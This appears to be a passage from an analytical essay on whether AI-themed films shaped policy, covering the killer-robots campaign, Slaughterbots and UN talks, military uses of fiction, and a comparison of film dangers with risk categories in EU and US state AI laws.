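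In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027". When Douthat asked whether the government could slow AI down if it became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. The interview is good evidence that the scenario reached a senior official, but not that it changed policy. The administration continued to promote rapid AI development, and the fear of losing to China that Vance expressed helps bring about the scenario's worse ending.

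### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its name suggests that it deliberately uses science fiction. Charli Carpenter, whose survey found that the phrase "killer robots" barely affected public opinion, also interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

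Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) gives a first-hand account of the early efforts to campaign against killer robots. A group of scientists and philosophers began raising the issue in 2009, but established disarmament organisations turned them down. The organisations feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood-style fears. The campaign did not launch until April 2013. The clearest documented effect of killer-robot films on policy toward these weapons is therefore a delay in the campaign against them.

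After the campaign started, its members adopted the term "killer robots" because journalists were already using such language. Marc Garlasco, an experienced campaigner, advised mentioning science fiction once and then moving on to the real world. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Campaigners spoke to governments and military lawyers about the laws of war and "meaningful human control" over attacks.

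Carpenter attended the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014, where delegates from 87 countries spoke. She heard no campaigner mention *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in the formal discussion. The speakers who did refer to science fiction wanted to portray the campaign as hype. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Newspapers also used the films. The Wall Street Journal, for example, illustrated its report with a still from *RoboCop*.

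Her observations are good evidence of how campaigners behaved in the meeting, but interviews are weaker evidence of their motives, since campaigners want to appear serious. The campaigners also did not avoid films completely. Carpenter's 2016 article cites two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

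### *Slaughterbots* and the UN talks

In November 2017, Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, who oppose autonomous weapons, released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. In it, a businessman on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill politicians and student activists. Campaigners showed the film in Geneva during the UN talks, and it attracted millions of views online.

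The film avoids two clichés, since its drones are not humanoid and do not rebel. People choose the victims. The defence analyst Paul Scharre still called it misleading, arguing that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for killing civilians, that terrorists would struggle to get large numbers of them, and that defences would exist. Russell and several colleagues replied that companies were already developing the necessary technology and that defences against swarms were inadequate. Evidence from the war in Ukraine has since supported both arguments. Factories make small attack drones by the million, but jamming, nets and shelter stop many of them.

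The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Its members agreed on 11 non-binding principles for autonomous weapons in 2019. A group of government experts has since worked on what an agreement might contain, and it must report to a review conference in November 2026. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest.

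The group works by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement that most want. In November 2025, 156 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. The United States had supported similar resolutions in the two previous years, under its previous government.

*Slaughterbots* helped publicise the dangers of autonomous weapons, but there is no treaty to credit it with. If imagery were enough to produce law, these weapons should be among the first AI dangers that countries banned, because they have had a memorable name, decades of publicity from Hollywood and a film made specifically about them.

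### Fiction in military planning

Military officials use the same films to explain what they fear from other countries, and Reynolds (2023) collects several examples in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In 2016 General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", by which he meant the problem of knowing what was in the mind of an armed machine. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines proved faster at making decisions.

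Campaigners could use Work's question to argue for a ban on such weapons, but it also suggests that the United States should build them first. Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators encourages an arms race and distracts from less dramatic uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence and choosing targets.

In April 2017, Work set up Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video. Although the comparison with Terminators came up in speeches, the money went to this image-sorting software. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who led the project, later told Congress that people needed to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction".

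Quotations like these show that officials use films to communicate, but not that the films changed their plans. The case for direct influence is stronger for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme that critics nicknamed "Star Wars". New America describes a council of science fiction writers and aerospace experts, organised by the novelist Jerry Pournelle, that sent reports to Reagan. He used some of their language in the 1983 speech that announced the programme. The writers advised him on policy directly, so their influence did not depend on him drawing his own lesson from a story.

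Even so, they were not Reagan's only source, since the Joint Chiefs had discussed missile defence with him in February 1983, a month before the speech. Science fiction writers also disagreed about the plan, which Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke thought technically impossible. David Parnas, a computer scientist on one of its advisory panels, resigned in 1985 because he did not think anyone could make its software trustworthy. The government spent billions of dollars on the programme but got little effective defence against missiles.

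The armed forces now also use fiction deliberately. According to New America, the US Marines use it to imagine future wars, the Army Cyber Institute presents possible threats in graphic novels, and military academies teach *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a future war. Reynolds accepts that such stories can help analysts escape habitual ways of thinking. They work best as a source of possibilities that planners then test.

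### Do laws follow films?

If films strongly influenced legislation, we would expect laws on advanced AI to concentrate on the dangers that films show most often. Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers similar ground. The table compares both with the films described earlier, so the ratings in its first column are only rough judgements.

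| Route | In films | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes its makers' control | Very common | Yes | Yes |
| Armed robots | Very common | Not listed | Only if a model commits a crime such as murder without real human oversight |
| A machine launches nuclear weapons | Common | Not listed | Not listed |
| Cyberattack | Common, usually as one step in a plot | Yes | Yes, if a model acts without real human oversight |
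| AI helps someone make a pathogen | Rare | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Occasional | Yes | Not listed |
| Coup or gradual displacement | Rare | Not listed | Not listed |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same pattern. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered help with CBRN weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

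The risks covered in the three texts mostly differ from those shown in films. Pathogens are prominent in all three, although films rarely show AI helping to make them, and none of the texts has a category for robots. The main overlap is loss of control, but researchers have warned about it for decades, so its inclusion is weak evidence that films influenced legislators.

The texts match the AI industry's own lists much better. Chin notes that the leading companies test for particular abilities under their safety frameworks, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, names three areas of consensus: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Many companies had published such frameworks before these laws passed. Legislators therefore probably took their categories from companies and researchers, so dangers that companies do not test for may get less attention.

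The comparison is an imperfect test because these texts apply mainly to companies that develop AI models. Governments control nuclear weapons and armies, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. This limited scope may explain why robots and missile launches are missing from the texts. Films could also affect whether legislators act but not which dangers they list.

Chin's examples from elsewhere show that AI risks can be categorized in other ways. One American framework describes the qualities of trustworthy AI without prescribing a list of risks. A Chinese one divides the risks of using AI into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. These differences are easier to explain by each government's institutions and priorities than by films, because audiences in many countries watch the same ones.

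Neither films nor these laws give much attention to coups or gradual displacement. SB 53's single-incident rule excludes a slow loss of power, so legislators would need a law based on long-term trends rather than a particular disaster to address it.
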